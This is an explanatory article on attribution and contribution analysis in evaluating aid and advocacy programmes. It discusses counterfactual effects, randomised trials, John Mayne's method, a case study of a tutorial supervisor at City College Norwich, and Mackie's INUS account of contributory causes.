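# Contribution Analysis and Attribution in the Evaluation of Aid and Advocacy

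## Three questions about an outcome with many causes

Attribution and contribution analysis are ways of connecting a change with a programme or campaign intended to produce it. Both belong to evaluation, the systematic assessment of a piece of work and its results. They matter most when many people worked toward the same change, as is nearly always the case in foreign aid and political advocacy. For example, vaccination rates may rise after an aid agency buys vaccines and a health ministry trains nurses, or a parliament may pass a law that a dozen groups lobbied for. An evaluator then has to work out what part, if any, each participant played in the result.

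Whoever commissions an evaluation usually chooses its subject. The commissioner is typically the aid agency, ministry or charitable foundation that paid for the work. The *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), published by the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose aid committee sets standards for donors, gives learning and accountability as the uses of an evaluation. Learning means finding out what worked and what didn't, to decide what to expand or stop, and accountability means showing taxpayers, donors and recipients what the money did. Both usually inform a decision about the next round of funding.

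That decision rests on beliefs about cause and effect, which evaluations test less often than one might expect. In *Lost Causal*, Lynn, Stachowiak and Coffman (2024) report from their experience as evaluators for American foundations, not from a count, that evaluations of complicated strategies more often describe what changed than investigate how or why. Some, they add, simply assume that the funded work contributed. They give an invented example in which a community has reduced homelessness and a foundation officer believes that paying nonprofit groups to lobby the local government was the key. A descriptive evaluation of this case describes how everybody helped. A causal evaluation finds only weak evidence for the lobbying and stronger evidence that residents' direct action, and the press coverage it earned, moved the policymakers, which would lead the officer to spend the next grant differently.

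The *intervention* is whatever is under evaluation, such as a programme, a project, a single grant or a campaign. The *outcome* is the change that the intervention's backers hoped to help cause, such as more vaccinated children rather than more syringes in a warehouse. A *theory of change* sets out the steps from activities to outcome and the assumptions on which each step depends. For a vaccination campaign, the steps might be that money buys vaccine, the vaccine reaches the clinics cold, nurses are there to give it, and parents hear about it and bring their children. The assumptions might include that the clinic's refrigerator has power and that parents trust the nurses, and a single false one can stop the whole chain. Howard White, who directed the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), a funder of studies on what works in development, has long pressed evaluators to write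 this chain down. White (2009) argued in *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation* that mapping the chain and testing its assumptions shows why an intervention worked, not only whether it did.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the intervention. Nobody observes it, which causes most of the difficulty in this field. The *counterfactual effect* is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual.

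People use the word "attribution" for at least three different questions about an outcome:

- The causal question: did the intervention help to cause the outcome?
- The counterfactual question: how much less of the outcome would there have been without the intervention?
- The share question: what fraction of the outcome belongs to the intervention, or to one of the actors behind it, if all the fractions have to add up to one?

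These three questions can have different answers, and an argument about "attribution" can go on for a long time when the two sides have different questions in mind.

### Four hundred vaccinated children

Suppose a district has 1,000 children. A foreign funder pays for a vaccination campaign, the health ministry organises it, and local clinics give the injections. By the end, 400 children have had the vaccine. Of those, 150 would have had it anyway, from a private doctor or on a routine visit.

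White (2009), in *Some Reflections on Current Debates in Impact Evaluation*, writes the effect of an intervention as the difference between Y₁, the value of some indicator with the intervention, and Y₀, its value without. Here Y₁ is 400 and Y₀ is 150, so the counterfactual effect is

Y₁ − Y₀ = 400 − 150 = 250 children.

A press release that credits the campaign with 400 vaccinations overstates its effect by 150.

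The causal question is also easy to answer in this case. If 250 children would have gone without the vaccine, the campaign helped to cause the outcome. But a campaign can also help to cause an outcome that would have happened without it. Suppose a second donor had been ready to run an identical campaign if the first had stayed away. All 400 children would then have had the vaccine either way, so the counterfactual effect of the first campaign is zero. Yet the children received the first donor's vaccine, and a history of the district that left out that campaign would be strange. The zero is very useful to a donor deciding where to send money next, because it shows that the money could have done more elsewhere, but it explains almost nothing about how these children came to have the vaccine.

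In the original case, the 250 children could be divided among the funder, the ministry and the clinics in several ways. The funder might claim all of them, because nothing would have started without its money, or 150, if it covered 60 per cent of the budget. The three partners might agree on a third each, or about 83 children. The clinics might point out that they did the vaccinating. Of the 1,000 children, 400 had the vaccine and 150 would have had it regardless, but these facts fit every division and give no reason to prefer one.

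Better data on the children would not help either. The 250 comes from comparing a district with the whole campaign to the same district with no campaign, so all three partners are either present or absent. An evaluator can also ask how many children would have missed the vaccine if only the funder had dropped out, or only the ministry, and can sometimes find the answer. But what one partner achieves may depend on what the others do, so the three partners' separate effects need not add up to 250. A funder that reports "we vaccinated 250 children" has rightly subtracted the 150, but it has also claimed the whole of the remainder for itself.

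### Where the 150 comes from

In the example, we assumed that 150 children would have had the vaccine anyway. In practice, evaluators have to estimate that number, and there are good ways to do so for interventions that reach many people.

The best known is the randomised controlled trial. In a trial with forty villages of fifty children each, the evaluators might draw lots to choose twenty villages that get the campaign and twenty that do not (the control group). If 400 of the 1,000 children in the campaign villages are vaccinated and 150 of the 1,000 in the control villages are, the control villages serve as the counterfactual and the estimate is again 250. White (2011), in *An Introduction to the Use of Randomized Control Trials*, calls this a "with versus without" analysis. The estimate applies to the group, and evaluators cannot identify the particular 250 children who were vaccinated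 because of the campaign.

Drawing lots matters because people who take part in a programme usually differ from those who do not, a problem known as selection bias. White gives an example from Bangladesh, using data from 2004. Among babies born in hospital, 115 of every 1,000 died in infancy, compared with 67 among the rest, who were mostly born at home. The hospital rate was higher because the mothers who went there were disproportionately women with risky pregnancies or complications. A fair comparison would be with equally risky births at home, where White expects the death rate would be well above 67 and most likely above 115. Selection bias can also make a programme look better than it is. When villages have to organise themselves to apply for a grant, the villages that win one tend to have strong community ties already, and a careless evaluator will credit the grant with creating them.

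Random assignment removes such differences, but only on average and only with enough units. White shows this with survey data on Zambian women. When he drew two women at random and put one in each group, one lived in the countryside and the other in town, and they had twelve and nine years of schooling. With 2,000 women, the groups were nearly the same: 66 and 64 per cent were rural, and the average schooling was 5.2 and 5.4 years.

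When evaluators cannot draw lots, they can look for a comparison group that resembles the participants. They can match each participant with a non-participant who was about equally likely to join, based on recorded characteristics. They can use a cut-off, such as a poverty line, and compare households just below it with households just above. They can also correct for a gap that existed at the start. Suppose the comparison villages were chosen by hand, and before the campaign 50 of their 1,000 children had the vaccine, compared with 100 in the campaign villages. Afterwards the figures are 150 and 400. The gap has grown from 50 to 250, so the estimated effect is 200, provided that the gap would have stayed at 50 without the campaign. The other two techniques also have limits. Matching cannot account for characteristics that nobody recorded, and the cut-off method estimates the effect only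 for households near the cut-off. White thinks evaluators should usually attempt a trial where one is feasible.

Often there are too few units for any statistical comparison, a situation evaluators call "small n". White and Phillips (2012) describe when this happens. A change to a country's tariffs or exchange rate applies to the whole country at once. An effort to strengthen a single organisation gives evaluators only one organisation to study. An advocacy campaign aimed at national policy has one legislature, which either passes the bill or does not. As the example of the two Zambian women suggests, a randomised experiment is impossible with only one country.

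Evaluators can get round this for some national policies. If a health insurance scheme is open to everyone, for example, they can still pick people at random, encourage only those people to enrol, and compare them with the rest. It is hard to see how they could do something similar for a tariff or a statute that binds everybody from the same day. Timing and politics can also rule out a trial. Evaluators nearly always have to plan a trial before the work begins, so a manager who requests one for a finished project is too late. White and his colleagues did not go ahead with a trial of health insurance in India after ministry staff told them that they could assign the scheme however they liked, but that the minister was sure to change the assignment.

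The counterfactual question still makes sense for a law or a reform, because a counterfactual does not have to come from a comparison group. White himself once studied the effect of aid on whole economies by constructing hypothetical national accounts for the case without it. But evaluators lack an agreed standard for a good estimate in such cases. White recalls in *Can we do small n impact evaluations?* that 3ie had over 200 outside reviewers assess more than 1,300 proposals for large statistical studies, and that the reviewers largely agreed on what they were looking for. He doubted that ten evaluators in a room could agree on the best design for a small-n study, or even on what a good design is.

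### White's objection

Many evaluators respond to this difficulty by arguing that since attribution cannot be shown in such cases, one should look for contribution instead. Aid Leap's *Contribution vs Attribution* (2015), a blog post by aid practitioners, jokes that somebody will smugly make this point at every workshop on evaluation. The post defines attribution as the idea that a change is "solely due to your intervention", and contribution as the idea that the intervention was one influence among many. On those definitions, evaluators almost always have to look for contribution, because almost nothing that an aid programme aims at has a single cause.

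White thinks the definition is mistaken. In *Some Reflections* he argues that people who prefer contribution because many factors are at work have confused attribution with *sole* attribution. Attributing part of a change to an intervention means estimating Y₁ − Y₀, which does not require denying that other factors mattered. On his account, analysis of attribution already includes contribution, because it identifies how much the intervention contributed to the overall change.

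He is surely right about the vaccination campaign. We can attribute 250 vaccinations to the campaign and still accept that none of them would have happened without willing parents and a passable road. The OECD's current definition of attribution does not require a sole cause either. Rogers (2014) observes in *Overview* that "causal attribution", "causal contribution" and "causal inference" are often used for the same process. To that extent, the contrast between attribution and contribution is a confusion about words.

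But White's reply addresses the counterfactual question and leaves the share question open. In his introduction to randomised trials, he notes that many donors use "attribution" to mean attribution to their own agency, and says that this is not his concern. He wants to know what the intervention did, whoever paid for it. That is a reasonable way to limit a research programme, but it will not satisfy everyone who commissions an evaluation. The University of Pennsylvania's *Whose Impact Is It, Anyway?* imagines a group that campaigns alongside others for women's right to own land. The bill passes, but any one of the groups would find it very hard to say "This is our impact." Telling them that attribution never meant sole attribution would be little help, because they already knew they had allies. They need a way to divide the credit, and Y₁ − Y₀ for the campaign as a whole does not supply one.

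The claim that attribution already includes contribution holds only where somebody can estimate Y₀ and the estimate captures what the intervention did. The standby donor case fails the second condition, because the campaign contributed to the outcome but had a counterfactual effect of zero. With a national law, evaluators usually can't estimate Y₀, at least not as a number. White and Phillips accept this, and suggest that in small-n cases evaluators can still place an intervention's effect on a rough scale from "no discernible impact" to "high impact", and judge whether it was necessary or sufficient for what happened. Those judgements require step-by-step evidence of how the outcome came about. Vaessen, in *Dealing with attribution in an increasingly interconnected and policy-saturated world*, written for the World Bank's evaluation group, argues that such "why" and "how" questions are at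 least as important as the question of what changed.

The dispute continues. IDS's *CDI@10*, a post from the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, criticises development economists for still equating rigour with measuring net effects, and its title proposes replacing impact evaluation with contribution analysis altogether. John Mayne, who devised contribution analysis, made a more modest case for it in *Contribution analysis* (Mayne 2008). He offered it for situations where an experiment is not practical, as a way to reach a credible answer to the causal question by checking an intervention's theory of change against the evidence.

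## How a contribution analysis is carried out

Contribution analysis began as a way to get more out of monitoring data, the figures a programme routinely collects while it runs. Mayne first worked on it with Canada's federal auditor-general, at a time when public managers increasingly had to account for outcomes. A manager who reports that 2,000 people finished a training course and that local unemployment fell implies a link between the two, but gives readers no reason to believe it. Mayne wanted managers to supply that reason in a "performance story" built mostly from data they already had.

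Nielsen and Lemire (2026), in *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, trace the idea to a 1999 paper in which Mayne sketched nine elements of such a story. In *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis*, Mayne (2001) arranged the work into six steps. Nielsen and Lemire think he was at first trying only to make the figures more useful to decision-makers, not to establish whether a programme had caused its results. That may be true of the 1999 paper, but the 2001 article has "addressing attribution" in its title, and Mayne writes in the abstract that performance measurement can help to do this.

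From 2008 Mayne recast the method as a way to evaluate complex programmes. He had earlier accepted that designs with a counterfactual were superior, but by 2011 he was saying that contribution analysis does without one and instead "builds a case for reasonably inferring causality". Until then other evaluators had published almost nothing on the method, apart from a 2007 article on a programme in Fiji. Many took it up after a European conference in 2010, which Mayne did not attend, and a special issue of *Evaluation* that he edited in 2012. They added tools for testing claims, and from about 2017 the discussion turned to what the claims mean. Nielsen and Lemire call these periods waves and count "four (maybe five)" of them. They also point out that Mayne was a practitioner who worked out most of the theory after the practice.

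In Mayne's 2019 version, the evaluator sets the causal question, builds a theory of change, gathers the existing evidence, assembles a contribution claim along with the challenges to it, looks for more evidence, and revises the claim. If the claim is still too weak, the seventh step is to return to the fourth. A contribution claim is a statement, with supporting evidence, that the intervention helped to cause the outcome in some specified way. Mayne did not prescribe a method for collecting that evidence, so two contribution analyses can look very different.

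### A tutorial supervisor in Norwich

City College Norwich, in the east of England, has almost 1,000 students in higher education, and 22 per cent of them have declared a learning difficulty or disability. These students used to trail the others by 10 per cent in continuation (still being in higher education a year and 14 days after starting) and by 6 per cent in attainment (getting a first or upper second class degree). The college created the post of Higher Education Tutorial Supervisor partly to close these gaps. The supervisor sees students one to one, helps them with study skills and paperwork, and refers them to other services when needed.

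Both gaps then closed. In *Supporting Students with Self-Declared Learning Difficulties and/or Disabilities* (2023), Collyer, Guy and Rhodes, who all worked at the college, tried to find out whether the supervisor had contributed to this. They were one of six teams in a pilot project that tried out evaluation methods for groups of students too small for the usual statistics. TASO, a centre for research on access to higher education and on how students fare there, describes the project in *Learning about evaluation with small cohorts* (2023).

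### Setting the question

In the first step, the evaluator should define a precise causal question and judge roughly how certain the answer needs to be, which depends on the decision it will inform. The evaluator also lists the other likely influences on the outcome and makes a first guess at whether the intervention could have mattered, given its size.

This step can fail in two ways. The commissioner may want an answer that the method cannot give, such as how much of the change the intervention caused, so either the question or the method has to change. Or the intervention may be too small to have contributed much to the result. It would be sensible to stop, for example, if someone proposed to test whether a single workshop had lowered national unemployment. Mayne accepted that there may be no point in going further when an important contribution is implausible from the start.

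The Norwich team asked what contribution, "if any", the supervisor had made to these students' module and degree results, continuation and wellbeing, but didn't say how sure the college needed to be of the answer. Such a contribution is plausible for one member of staff and roughly 200 students. The other possible causes they named were the students' tutors, the library, counsellors, private tuition and several kinds of financial help. They expected to be less sure of effects further from the tutorials, because more things influence a final degree than influence whether a student leaves the supervisor's office feeling calmer.

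The outcome is also worth checking at this stage. Collyer and colleagues acknowledge that a few individuals can shift the figures considerably when groups are small. In a graduating year with 50 such students, three results would move the attainment rate by 6 per cent, as much as the original gap. The report gives figures for the gaps beforehand but not afterwards, so a reader can't judge how much of the improvement might be due to chance.

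### Building the theory of change

Next, the evaluator writes the theory of change and notes what could break each link. Mayne borrowed a way of sorting the results in the chain by how much the programme influences them. The programme controls some directly, such as whether tutorials take place. It directly influences others, such as whether the students who attend learn to plan their work. It has only an indirect influence on results such as degrees, which have many other causes.

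Nielsen and Lemire report that Mayne, in his last writings, distinguished two kinds of assumption. A cause-effect assumption is that one thing leads to another, such as that tutorials improve study skills. A causal link assumption concerns the events and conditions needed for that to happen, such as students turning up, the supervisor listening, and the advice suiting the course. Evaluators can't observe cause-effect assumptions directly, but they can often check causal link assumptions, so Mayne proposed using the causal link assumptions to test the cause-effect ones. Eight of his twelve criteria for a good theory of change are about assumptions.

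A theory of change fails if it gives no plausible route from the activities to the outcome. It also fails, less visibly, if it is too vague for any evidence to count against it. For example, almost any set of interviews would be consistent with the claim that "support improves student success."

A single causal chain may be too crude for a large programme. Koleros and Mayne (2019) describe an evaluation of police reform in the Democratic Republic of Congo in *Using Actor-Based Theories of Change to Conduct Robust Evaluation in Complex Settings*. They built smaller theories of change around particular actors and nested them inside the overall one.

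The Norwich team's theory of change needed only one level, but it took several attempts. The team started from a standard template, which produced something like a list of events in order. Colleagues at Manchester Metropolitan University then helped them add the reasons why each event should lead to the next, such as students' growing belief that they could do the work. Their most useful step was to draw a second diagram with no supervisor in it. In it, students find the college's policies for themselves, go straight to the library, pay for a tutor or talk to their families, and one box reads "exercise / animal therapy / crying zone". This second chain also ends in better degrees. The team therefore had rival explanations on paper before the interviews and could ask about them. Their published theory of change, *Higher Education Tutorial Supervisor role* (2023), keeps four: tutors, the library,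 outside wellbeing support, and a disability allowance approved before the student enrolled.

The last two links in the main chain are arithmetic. Higher assessment marks raise the module mark, and higher module marks raise the degree result. So any doubt about whether the supervisor improved degree results is about the earlier part of the chain, namely whether assessment marks rose by enough, and in enough modules, to matter.

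### Gathering what is already known

The evaluator now reviews existing evidence on whether the activities and results happened, whether the assumptions are sound, and what part other influences played. This shows which links in the chain are well supported and which lack evidence. Rejecting a claim at this stage also takes the least work. If attendance records show that hardly anybody came to the tutorials, the evaluator can drop that chain without interviewing any students. In Mayne's 2008 scheme, the evaluator completes the first four steps without collecting new data beyond some conversations with people in the programme, perhaps a few experts, and a literature search.

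The Norwich team nearly reversed this order. In the third step, it reviewed published research and carried out new fieldwork, which ran from November 2022 to January 2023. It interviewed nine students for 15 to 45 minutes each and held two discussion groups with staff, one of five people and one of nine. It examined the college's own records only in the fifth step.

The nine students were all women who had volunteered, had used the supervisor's help, and were still enrolled. One of the three questions was about continuation, so the students who had left were best placed to contradict the theory. The team spoke to none of them, citing practical constraints.

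The order of work may also have put them at a disadvantage. If they had looked at the records early, they might have seen which before-and-after figures the college lacked while they could still plan the interviews with that gap in mind.

### Assembling the claim and the challenges to it

In the fourth step the evaluator puts the links together into a first version of the claim and looks for where it is weakest. The evaluator checks whether any links rest on little evidence, and whether anyone who knows the programme disagrees and why.

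The Norwich team had five chains, all starting from a tutorial, which covered academic policies, study skills, live assessments such as presentations, money, and wellbeing. The team set out its reasoning in full for study skills. Staff and students confirmed that students with learning difficulties often struggle with writing, note-taking and organising essays. Students said the supervisor had helped them manage their time and see deadlines coming, which made them less worried and more motivated. Some said they had stayed on their course or done better in their modules because of this help. There was also evidence that tutors and the library had helped. The team concluded that tutorials on study skills make "a contribution" to closing the attainment gap.

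Delahais and Toulemonde, two evaluators who wrote in 2012 about five years of using the method, suggested keeping such evidence in a table, with a row for each piece of evidence on each link. The evaluator records the source, whether it confirms or refutes the link, and how strong it is. A simplified table for the study-skills chain might look like this:

| Link or assumption | Source | Confirms or refutes | Strength |
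|---|---|---|---|
| These students find academic work difficult | Student interviews, staff groups | Confirms | Strong |
| The supervisor offered help with academic work | Tutorial records, online announcements | Confirms | Good |
| The help made students less worried and more motivated | Student interviews | Confirms | Strong |
| Students stayed on and got better module marks because of it | Student interviews | Confirms | Strong |
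| Tutors and the library also helped | Student interviews | Confirms | Not rated |
| Final degree results improved because of it | Staff groups, attendance and marks of the students interviewed | Not confirmed | Weak |

The college assigned the first four ratings, and the "weak" in the last row is inferred from the reasons the team gave for not confirming that link. The table makes it clear that the claim depends on the nine interviews. The template that Nielsen and Lemire adapted from Delahais and Toulemonde includes example entries that rate a programme's registry data as strong and interviews with four stakeholders as medium. These entries are not rules, but an evaluator who followed them would probably lower the ratings in the third and fourth rows.

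Nothing in the table refutes a link between the supervisor and better results. The theory may be right, or the team may have had few sources likely to report bad news. In another evaluation, Delahais and Toulemonde studied two European Commission programmes that paid organisations to run citizens' debates about the future of the European Union. They tested the theory of change in 21 case studies, and tried in each to balance the evidence for and against every intended contribution. The evidence supported the first links in the theory, as most participants had been enthusiastic, but not the later ones. The debates got no coverage in the mass media and started no discussion outside the room, so they had no influence on public opinion and the contribution claim failed.

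The programme managers strongly challenged the draft, and the evaluators had to support several findings with more evidence or reword them. Managers are probably quicker to find the weak links in a negative story than in a flattering one, so an evaluator whose draft pleases everyone may need to ask someone to critique it.

### Seeking more evidence

The fifth step is meant to strengthen the links that looked weak in the fourth. The evaluator might use a survey, a case study, a closer evaluation of one component, or a comparison of places where the programme ran differently. The step fails if the new evidence is negative, or if the evaluator only collects more support for links that were already strong.

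Something similar happened in Norwich, where the team searched staff notes on each student's tutorials, read the supervisor's announcements on the college's online learning platform, and walked round the building to see tutorials in progress. This confirmed that the supervisor was doing the job, which few people would have doubted. The team also collected attendance data for the students they had interviewed, to see whether attendance was related to use of the supervisor. They don't report what they found, and because all of those students had seen the supervisor, the data couldn't show how often similar students attended without that help.

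The evidence was weakest for the final degree result. To strengthen it, the evaluators would have needed either graduates to interview or degree results from before and after the post began, broken down by who had used the supervisor, but they had neither.

### When the claim is good enough

Mayne gave four conditions for inferring that an intervention made a contribution:

- *Plausibility*: the intervention rests on a reasoned theory of change.
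- *Fidelity*: the staff carried out the activities.
- *A verified theory of change*: the expected results occurred, and the assumptions behind the links held.
- *Other influences*: the evaluator has examined the other factors, and either shown that they mattered little or recognised their part in the result.

In 2011 he made disproving alternative explanations a separate, fifth condition. The fourth condition allows other factors to have contributed alongside the intervention. For example, a library that also helped the students is part of the causal package, the set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome.

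Mayne knew that these conditions leave a lot to judgement. The aim is a claim that a reasonable person is more likely to agree with than before, though it will probably not be foolproof. The third condition is the main difference between a contribution analysis and an ordinary progress report, because a programme can have a sensible theory and competent staff and still achieve nothing.

Collyer and colleagues rated their claim against each of the four conditions, using one red, amber or green rating for how far it met the condition and another for how good the evidence was. They added some tests from process tracing, a technique for checking a causal claim about a single case by looking for the traces the cause would have left. One question they asked was how likely the improvements would have been without the supervisor. This is a counterfactual question, and although Mayne had said that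 contribution analysis does without a counterfactual, it is hard to see how they could have avoided asking it.

The claim met the conditions on plausibility, fidelity and other influences. On the third condition, the team judged that the supervisor had made a significant contribution to the immediate results and to intermediate ones such as continuation and wellbeing, but they could not confirm a contribution to final degree results. In a shorter account of the same work, *Contribution Analysis case study*, Collyer, Guy and Rhodes (2023) state that the third condition was the only one the programme did not meet, and that the pilot left no time for the repeated testing that Mayne's last step requires.

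The team still concluded that there is "strong evidence" that the supervisor contributes to closing the gaps in both continuation and attainment. City College Norwich repeated this claim in its announcement, *College support improves outcomes for higher education students with learning difficulties* (2023). But the attainment gap is a gap in degree classes, and degree results were what the team had failed to confirm. The evidence supports a smaller claim, that the supervisor helped some students to stay on their courses, cope better and, by their own account, get better marks in their modules.

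Even the smaller claim has a rival explanation that the team did not list. The first supervisor started in November 2019 and the second in October 2020, so the early years of the post overlapped with the pandemic, which disrupted teaching and assessment. If the college relaxed its deadlines or changed its exams in that period, students who struggle with deadlines and exams might have gained more than others. This may not have happened, but the fourth condition is meant to ensure that evaluators check.

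In *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* (2019), Mayne argued that stakeholders' opinions about the contribution are not central to a credible claim, and that the evaluator needs a causal narrative, an account of how one thing led to the next. The Norwich interviews contain both opinions and causal accounts. A student who says that her supervisor was integral to her success is giving an opinion. If she says that the supervisor drew up a plan showing when each essay was due, and that she then finished the essays one at a time, she is describing steps that someone can check against the tutorial notes and submission dates.

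An outside reader also helps. In an evaluation published in 2017, Delahais and Toulemonde asked whether two research centres had contributed to sustainable forest management in six countries of the Congo Basin. They drew on 65 interviews, 130 documents and three case studies, and found that the centres had contributed most through national management standards and the criteria for certifying timber companies. A steering group read all the working documents, several researchers read the first case study, and a separate reviewer went through the key findings and marked the questionable ones. A similar review would have made the Norwich report more convincing, because college staff were assessing a college post, largely from interviews that the college conducted.

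### What it costs and how well evaluators do it

The Congo Basin study was a large undertaking. Delahais and Toulemonde, who are experienced users of the method, describe their approach as demanding in both resources and skills. In a 2012 article that Nielsen and Lemire quote, they say that they "cannot promise to deliver a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal issues". To reduce the work, Downes and colleagues merged the first steps and narrowed the scope of the analysis when they evaluated the effects of research programmes on society.

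In Norwich, three people who also had other jobs worked on three questions and five causal chains. They warn that the process can take months, and that a college, which typically has no research department, may need its answer sooner. They might have done better to choose one question, probably the one about continuation, and use the time saved to track down students who had left.

They were also disappointed that they could not say how large the contribution was, which they thought might make it hard to persuade managers and funders to pay for a second supervisor. Mayne (2019), in *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors*, confirms that the method does not by itself show the size of a contribution, or even which of several causes mattered most.

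Nielsen and Lemire come closest to showing whether Norwich is typical, though their review covers only part of the field. They searched ten evaluation journals for articles published from 2001 to 2023 with "contribution analysis" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 202 and discarded 169 that neither applied the method nor discussed it explicitly. The remaining 33 were all by authors other than Mayne, and 18 had appeared in one journal, *Evaluation*. Adding 20 of Mayne's own publications brought the total to 53.

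They admit that this leaves out subject journals and the reports that evaluators write for clients. Most contribution analyses are presumably in such client reports, including the Norwich report. So the review is a good guide to how specialists have developed the method, but not to how people ordinarily use it. Nielsen and Lemire cite another evaluator, McDavid, who suggests that some of the ordinary work is contribution analysis only in name.

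Their remedy is a set of quality standards modelled on those of realist evaluation, a related approach. The tentative list has eight headings. Among other things, evaluators should explain why they chose to test some links and not others, use several kinds of data, test alternative explanations systematically and openly, and recruit informants who can supply the evidence the analysis needs. Norwich would do well on several of these but badly on recruitment, since its informants could not give evidence about degree results.

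Standards of this kind would make contribution analyses easier to compare and criticise. But nearly all the items concern what the evaluator did, and none specifies how strong the evidence must be before someone may claim a contribution, or limits the final claim to the links that passed. An evaluation could meet every one of them and still put its only unconfirmed result in the headline, as the Norwich report did.

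## What it means to be a contributory cause

The Norwich team concluded that study-skills tutorials made "a contribution" to closing the attainment gap. This could mean that the gap would have stayed open without the tutorials, or only that they were among the things that helped. In *Making causal claims*, Mayne (2012) proposed that an intervention contributes to an outcome when it is a necessary part of a package of causes that together were sufficient for that outcome. He called such an intervention a *contributory cause*. The idea comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, and "necessary" has a weaker meaning in it than most readers would assume.

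### Mackie's house fire

In Mackie's example, investigators conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. He takes them to mean that the short circuit, the flammable material beside it and the lack of a sprinkler in the right place were together enough to cause the fire, and that the other two would not have been enough without the short circuit. They can't mean that the short circuit was enough on its own, because the house would not have burned without the flammable material or with a well-placed sprinkler. They also can't mean that the fire needed a short circuit, because someone could have set the house alight by knocking over a lit oil stove.

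This can be written as a rule:

The outcome occurs if (A and B and C) or (D and E).

Each bracket is a causal package. In the first, A is the short circuit, B the flammable material and C the lack of a sprinkler. In the second, D is the overturned stove and E a curtain within reach of its flames. A real list would be much longer, but suppose this house can burn in only these two ways.

Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition. The short circuit, A, is insufficient because it does not cause a fire without B and C. It is a necessary part of its bracket because B and C do not cause a fire without it. The bracket is unnecessary because D and E would also burn the house, and it is sufficient because a fire follows whenever A, B and C are all present.

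The short circuit is necessary to its package, but the fire could still have started without it. In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens (2007) states the theory by replacing "necessary" with "non-redundant", which is harder to misread. He adds that, for his purposes, it is enough to say that a cause is a non-redundant part of a sufficient condition.

Other fields have arrived at much the same idea. Lawyers call it the NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set), and Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, treats the NESS and INUS formulas as two wordings of one intuition. Epidemiologists speak of sufficient causes made up of component causes. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, point out that the strength of a component cause depends on how common the other components are. Short circuits burn down more houses in a town where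 people keep newspapers beside the wiring. Similarly, a programme can work in one district and fail in the next even if staff run it the same way in both.

Mayne applied the idea to a programme that trains teachers to help girls learn. The training can improve girls' results only if the teachers are willing to use it, parents let their daughters attend school and study at home, the girls can get there, and the school has room for them. These supporting factors and the training make up the package. If parents keep their daughters at home, the package is incomplete and results won't improve, however good the training was. Extra lessons outside school might also raise the girls' results, but as part of a different package.

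This gave Mayne a new way to describe a theory of change, as a package made up of the intervention and the assumptions. An evaluator who checks the assumptions is therefore checking whether the package was complete.

### From contribution to counterfactual effect

A funder who reads that its grant was a necessary part of a sufficient package may conclude that the outcome depended on the grant. That conclusion needs three premises:

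1. The intervention was a necessary part of a causal package.
2. The package was sufficient for the outcome, and every part of it was in place.
3. No other complete package was present, and none would have formed if the intervention had been absent.

These premises imply that the outcome would not have happened without the intervention. In the house example, removing the short circuit leaves the first bracket incomplete. The third premise rules out the second bracket, and the house could not burn any other way, so there is no fire. But suppose somebody had also knocked the stove over beside the curtain that night. The first two premises would still be true of the short circuit, but the house would have burned without it.

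Mayne's definition of a contributory cause consists of the first two premises. In his original 1965 version, Mackie added that the short circuit caused this particular fire only if every sufficient package without a short circuit was absent that night. This condition covers only part of the third premise, because it rules out packages that were present that night but not ones that would have formed later.

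### A funder in reserve

Suppose a foundation pays $40,000 for a village well. A drilling crew is available, the landowner has agreed and there is water underground. These conditions are enough to produce a well with the money, but not without any money. The grant is therefore a contributory cause of the well.

If a second foundation had approved an identical grant in case the first one declined, like the standby donor in the vaccination example, the contribution claim would still be true, but the counterfactual effect on the well would again be zero. The third premise fails because a replacement package would have formed.

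The first foundation's grant may still have achieved something, because the second foundation still has its $40,000. If the second foundation spends that money on a well in another village that would otherwise have gone without, the first foundation's grant has led to one extra well, though not the one in its annual report. If the second foundation leaves the money in the bank, there is no extra well. The first foundation would have to find out what the second did with its money to learn what its own grant achieved.

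In practice, it is seldom so clear what a backup funder would have done. If the second foundation would have paid with probability *p*, the expected counterfactual effect of the first grant is 1 − *p* wells, so a 60 per cent chance of a replacement gives an expected effect of 0.4 wells. If the second foundation would certainly have paid, but a year later, the effect is one extra year of water. In all these cases, it is equally true that the first grant contributed to the well.

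Befani calls this problem pre-emption in *Models of Causality and Causal Inference*, a review for Britain's aid ministry to which Mayne also gave input. Two enemies are after a man crossing a desert. One makes a hole in his water bottle and the other, unaware of this, poisons the water. The water leaks out and the man dies of thirst. A comparison with an identical man whose bottle had no hole would show no effect, because that man would have died of the poison. Yet an autopsy would show that the first man died of thirst, so the hole did cause his death.

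Befani sees the same thing in policy. People who fail to get into a programme sometimes reach the same result another way, so a trial shows no difference between them and the participants. She argues that evaluators can then conclude that the programme had no net effect, but not that it played no causal part in what the participants achieved. She is right about causation, but for a funder deciding whether to run the programme again, the success of the people it turned away may be the most important finding in the study.

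A backup is also easy to miss. An evaluator could interview everyone in the village and examine the well, the contract and the bank transfer without learning that a second foundation existed. Those sources cover what happened, which is the subject of the first two premises. Evidence for the third premise is more likely to be in the board minutes of the second foundation, which took no action.

Mayne's method has evaluators consider other influences on the outcome, but he did not make them central. In *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* he argued that external causal factors play only a limited role in arriving at a contribution claim. This approach may be defensible when the claim is only that the intervention helped, but it is a poor basis for claiming that the outcome depended on the intervention.

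### Two campaigns, either of which was enough

In a second case, which involves no backup, a minister bans lead paint after reading two reports, one from a doctors' association and one from a parents' group. Either report alone would have persuaded her. Each report, together with her power to issue the ban, formed a package sufficient for the ban, so each campaign was a contributory cause.

The third premise fails for each campaign, this time because the other package was already present. The parents' report would have led to the ban without the doctors, and vice versa. Each campaign therefore has a counterfactual effect of zero on the ban, though there would have been no ban if neither had taken place. Mackie's extra condition of 1965 would mean that neither campaign caused the ban, which is hard to accept.

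Philosophers call this overdetermination, and several have tried to define causes in a way that allows for it. Andreas and Günther (2022) set aside the information that the outcome occurred and then ask, roughly, whether the outcome would follow from the supposed cause and some of the other facts. The ban follows from the doctors' report and the fact that it would persuade the minister, so we need not ask what would have happened without the report. On their account, as on Mayne's, the report helped cause the ban, which fits most people's sense that the doctors did help.

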